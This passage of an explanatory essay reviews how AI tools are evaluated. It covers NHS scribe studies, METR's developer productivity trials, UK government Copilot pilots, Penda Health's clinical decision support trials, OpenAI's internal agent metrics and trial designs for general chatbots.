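*Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) sets out a study of four NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and mental health services. To take part, a trust must use a scribe that its maker has registered with the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and that appears on NHS England's supplier registry. TORTUS advertises its scribe as the first to be certified as a Class IIa medical device, which requires assessment by an outside body. These checks help buyers exclude unsuitable products, but they don't show how often the latest version of a scribe makes mistakes in a particular clinic.

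NHS England also has guidance on scribes, which HTN says the London findings helped to inform. The four-trust study should give NHS England better evidence on productivity. Morris and colleagues consider randomisation infeasible, so they plan to compare trends before and after adoption, using at least 12 months of earlier data and six months of later data. A full year of earlier data helps to separate the scribe's effect from seasonal changes. If a trust has only six months of data on each side, they will use a simple before-and-after comparison. They prefer trusts whose records show which consultations used the scribe, and any hospital planning to monitor a scribe should ask for this feature.

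The study's results are due in February 2027, but they will not cover the accuracy of notes or patients' own accounts of their experience. NHS trusts will therefore need their own audits and patient surveys, whatever the results show about time and cost.

Responsibility for overseeing scribes is less settled in the United States. GAO concluded in July 2026 that policymakers need more information about how the tools perform before they can decide how much oversight is appropriate. It asked how federal agencies and insurers could ensure that payments are correct, but made no recommendations. It also found few independent studies of accuracy. However, vendors and hospitals have less reason to collect and publish performance data until rules require it.

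## Using the same methods on other AI assistants

Researchers have also evaluated AI assistants for programming, office work and clinical advice, and one AI company has published figures on its own staff's use of AI. The lessons about comparison groups and self-reports apply to all of these, but most assistants are harder to study than scribes.

### Programming

In METR's trial, software developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. The trial used a design that the scribe trials avoided. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomised tasks instead of people. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided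 whether they could use AI for it. The researchers defined the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The 19% estimate comes from 246 tasks. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for that.

The developers timed themselves, with screen recordings as a check, so unlike some scribe studies, the trial didn't compare impressions with logs. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6). The effect of AI was harder to judge, because people can observe how long a task took but have to guess how long it would have taken otherwise.

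Setting the list of tasks in advance also mattered. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so a company that measured output in lines of code would have reported a large gain even though the tools slowed these developers down.

Coding tools then improved, and METR began a second trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, compare its results with the original estimate:

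| Developers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others ran AI agents while doing something else, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

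If developers keep some tasks out of a trial, researchers can miss most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The overall saving is 25%, but if the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will find only 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

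Methods without a control group can err in the other direction. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. But people do some tasks only because AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher spends one hour with AI on a dashboard that would take ten hours by hand and is worth two hours of the researcher's time. The time ratio is ten, but the gain is only the two hours of value minus the hour spent, because nobody would have built the dashboard by hand. Epoch AI gives the same warning about similar estimates for the developers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR (2026) tried to avoid the problem by surveying 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, but respondents still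 had to imagine working without it.

A trial can also give every participant AI and compare models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to give up AI, so enthusiasts had less reason to decline to take part. But the pilot measured only the difference between two models, on one task chosen by the researchers.

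Faster coding also doesn't guarantee more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used difference-in-differences on data from 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output didn't rise to match. When developers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review their code and sent a larger share of it back for changes. A study that timed only the person using the agent would miss this extra work.

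### Office work

The UK government has evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, in several trials. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest, which gave Copilot to 20,000 government employees from October to December 2024. IDM's *UK Government trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82% would not want to go back to working without it.

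The 26 minutes come from users' own estimates and amount to about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points. Civil servants do different work and may judge AI's effect better, but an error about a sixth as large would be enough for them to report saving 26 minutes a day when they had saved nothing.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) studied a smaller group using more methods. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*, the department issued 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and combined usage data with diaries, interviews and observed exercises. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that about 300 people agreed to let the department analyse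 their data. Staff with Copilot made slides over seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed corrections, which could take longer than the time saved.

Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the evaluators found small time savings for most uses, particularly writing, but "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". This is consistent with the larger trial, because people can save time on a document without their department getting more done. The evaluators could also have missed a change in productivity, because a department has no equivalent of a completed visit to count, and 300 people would be too few to detect a gain of a few percent in most measures of output.

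The department could have learned more from its randomly chosen staff by also picking a random group to go without a licence for three months. Giving both groups the same diaries and exercises would have allowed an intention-to-treat comparison at little extra cost. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports a saving of 19 minutes a day among 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions. But according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, that department's evaluation also relied on self-reports, did not allocate licences at random and had no measurements from before the trial.

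### Clinical advice

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's entries during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, after Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

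For everyone else, AI Consult ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer red ones unresolved than clinicians who didn't. Penda responded with coaching and feedback on individual performance, so the later results measure the software and the coaching together.

Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. When GPT-4.1 judged the visits instead, the reductions were 19% and 22%. As in the audits of scribes, the result depends on the reviewer, and buyers have reason to be wary when a company uses one of its models to grade another.

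The reviewers also had only the written record, so they couldn't always distinguish better care from better notes. According to the paper, Penda would need to use the tool in 13.9 visits to prevent one treatment error, a reduction of 7.2 percentage points. If that is 13% of the original rate, about 55% of visits without the tool had a treatment error. Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients seen without the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those seen with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the errors evidently didn't stop patients from recovering, so preventing some of them might barely change patients' outcomes.

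A second trial at Penda tested this directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study. The primary outcome was treatment failure, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and death. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

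After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw result was in the opposite direction. Some clinics supplied very different shares of the two groups' patients. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients treated with the tool and 9% of the others. Splitting the clinicians within each clinic, as Penda had done before, would probably have made the result depend less on the statistical model.

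Doctors again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. But the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell only as much as treatment errors did in the first study, by 13%, the trial would have needed roughly

1.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.0174 × 0.9826) / 0.0026² ≈ 64,000

patients in each group, where 1.5 is the researchers' allowance for similarities among patients of the same clinician. That is 13 times as many as they enrolled. The trial makes a large benefit within two weeks unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one.

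### A company measuring its own use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers how much the company's researchers use AI agents, how they spend their own time, and outputs such as code and experiments. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlights how much the results varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running models.

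The time an AI agent saves depends on more than its success rate. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, while delegating it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes. If failed attempts are worthless and someone must then do the task by hand, a 46% success rate saves an average of 38 minutes per task, while a 25% rate saves nothing.

The rise from 23% to 46% could also come partly from a change in the tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would double without any improvement in the agents. The agents very probably did improve, and researchers may have given them harder tasks as their trust grew, in which case the published rise understates the improvement. OpenAI could settle this by running old and new agents on the same random sample of tasks.

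Outsiders can test OpenAI's released models on their own tasks and check whether the published figures are consistent with each other. They can't inspect the tasks behind the 46%, check who decided what counted as successful, or find out how fast the same researchers would have worked without agents. Costs are also hard to verify. According to The Rundown AI, an earlier OpenAI report in the series valued its agents' work at public prices, which don't show what the company pays. That report also converted the agents' running time into eight-hour "workdays", a measure that would go up if agents became slower.

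Giving outside researchers access to a company's internal data helps only partly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, though that is better than relying on the company's alone.

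### Why general chatbots are harder

A scribe is easier to evaluate than a general chatbot because it does one main task, which clinicians previously did without it. The EHR logs the time spent on notes, the clinician signs each note, and reviewers can check the note against a recording. Programming assistants have some of these advantages, since developers keep a record of every change and can test their code. A general chatbot may help the same person with a tax form, a school essay and a worrying symptom, and often nobody records the outcome.

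| What is missing | Design that could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline task | Randomised access, judged by a broad outcome such as exam marks or hours worked | Small effects on broad outcomes need very large samples |
| Conversations that researchers can read | Outcome data linked to use, with consent | Privacy risks; people who refuse may differ from those who agree |
| Data on people who never used the tool | Staggered release to whole schools, workplaces or towns in random order | Fewer independent units; some people wait |
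| A natural control group | Randomised encouragement, such as free training for a random half | Encouragement may barely change use |

In a randomised access trial, a university could give a random half of its students a subscription to a paid chatbot and compare their exam marks with those of the other half. The researchers wouldn't have to decide in advance what students use it for. But students without a subscription can use a free chatbot, so the trial would mostly compare a better chatbot with a worse one.

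Randomised encouragement leaves everyone free to choose whether to use an AI assistant. As in the UCLA scribe trial, researchers can estimate the effect per additional user by dividing the difference in outcome between the groups by the difference in use. If free training raises the share of employees who use a chatbot from 40% to 50%, and average weekly working time falls by three minutes, the estimated effect is a saving of 30 minutes a week per additional user. This estimate applies only to people who used the chatbot because of the training, and it will be wrong if the training also taught them to work faster without AI. The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in use, so a trial with a 10-percentage-point difference needs 100 times as many people as one in which everyone in one group uses the chatbot and nobody in the other does.

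Randomising individuals fails when the tool also affects people who don't use it. Higher medical bills can raise premiums for everyone, and a student's AI-assisted essay can lower a classmate's rank. Releasing a tool to whole schools at different times captures effects inside each school, but not effects on the job market its graduates enter. Students in the same school resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With groups of *m* people whose outcomes have a correlation of *ρ*, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many people as one that randomises individuals. For classes of 30 with a correlation of 0.1, it needs nearly four times as many.

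Linking people's use of an assistant to their exam results, medical records or tax data lets researchers study outcomes without reading private conversations. Setting up these links can take years, and people who ask a chatbot about the most sensitive matters may be the least willing to agree to them. Contacting people directly to follow up can also work if researchers pay for it. In Penda's first study, routine calls reached fewer than 40% of patients, while research assistants in the second trial kept calling and lost contact with only about 1%.

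### Do slow trials measure obsolete models?

A common objection is that by the time researchers publish a trial, nobody uses the model they tested. METR's original result may have reversed within a year. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and published their paper in June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Their tool used GPT-4o, and they describe their results as a benchmark for that time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

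The objection's numbers are right, but much of the delay is avoidable. Enrolment in the second Penda trial took only 12 weeks. It began four days after the first study ended, in the same network of clinics, because Penda already had the software and records it needed. The first study's results were public within about three months. An organisation that stays set up to run randomised trials can test new versions as they arrive. METR's pilot shows how to compare a new model with an old one when nobody will work without AI.

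Researchers can also test a policy of providing whatever version of an assistant is current, instead of testing a single model. A trial could give one group this access for two years and make the other group wait. The result would be an average over several versions, so it couldn't show which one helped, but it would still be relevant to employers and hospitals because they usually buy subscriptions that update automatically. However, the waiting group would go without the tool for two years, which few people would now accept for a general chatbot.

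Some findings may also hold for later models. Better software doesn't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without it, and someone still has to check the result even if it is written faster. Researchers should retest these findings too, because a sufficiently reliable tool might need much less checking.

The objection is hardest to answer for rare or slow outcomes. At the second Penda trial's pace of about 113 patients a day, it would take just over three years to enroll the 128,000 needed to detect a 13% fall in treatment failure. Ten times as many clinics could enroll them in under four months, but someone would have to pay for the follow-up calls. Without such a trial, a health system would have to choose its next model using benchmark scores and reviews of written records, neither of which shows whether patients recover.
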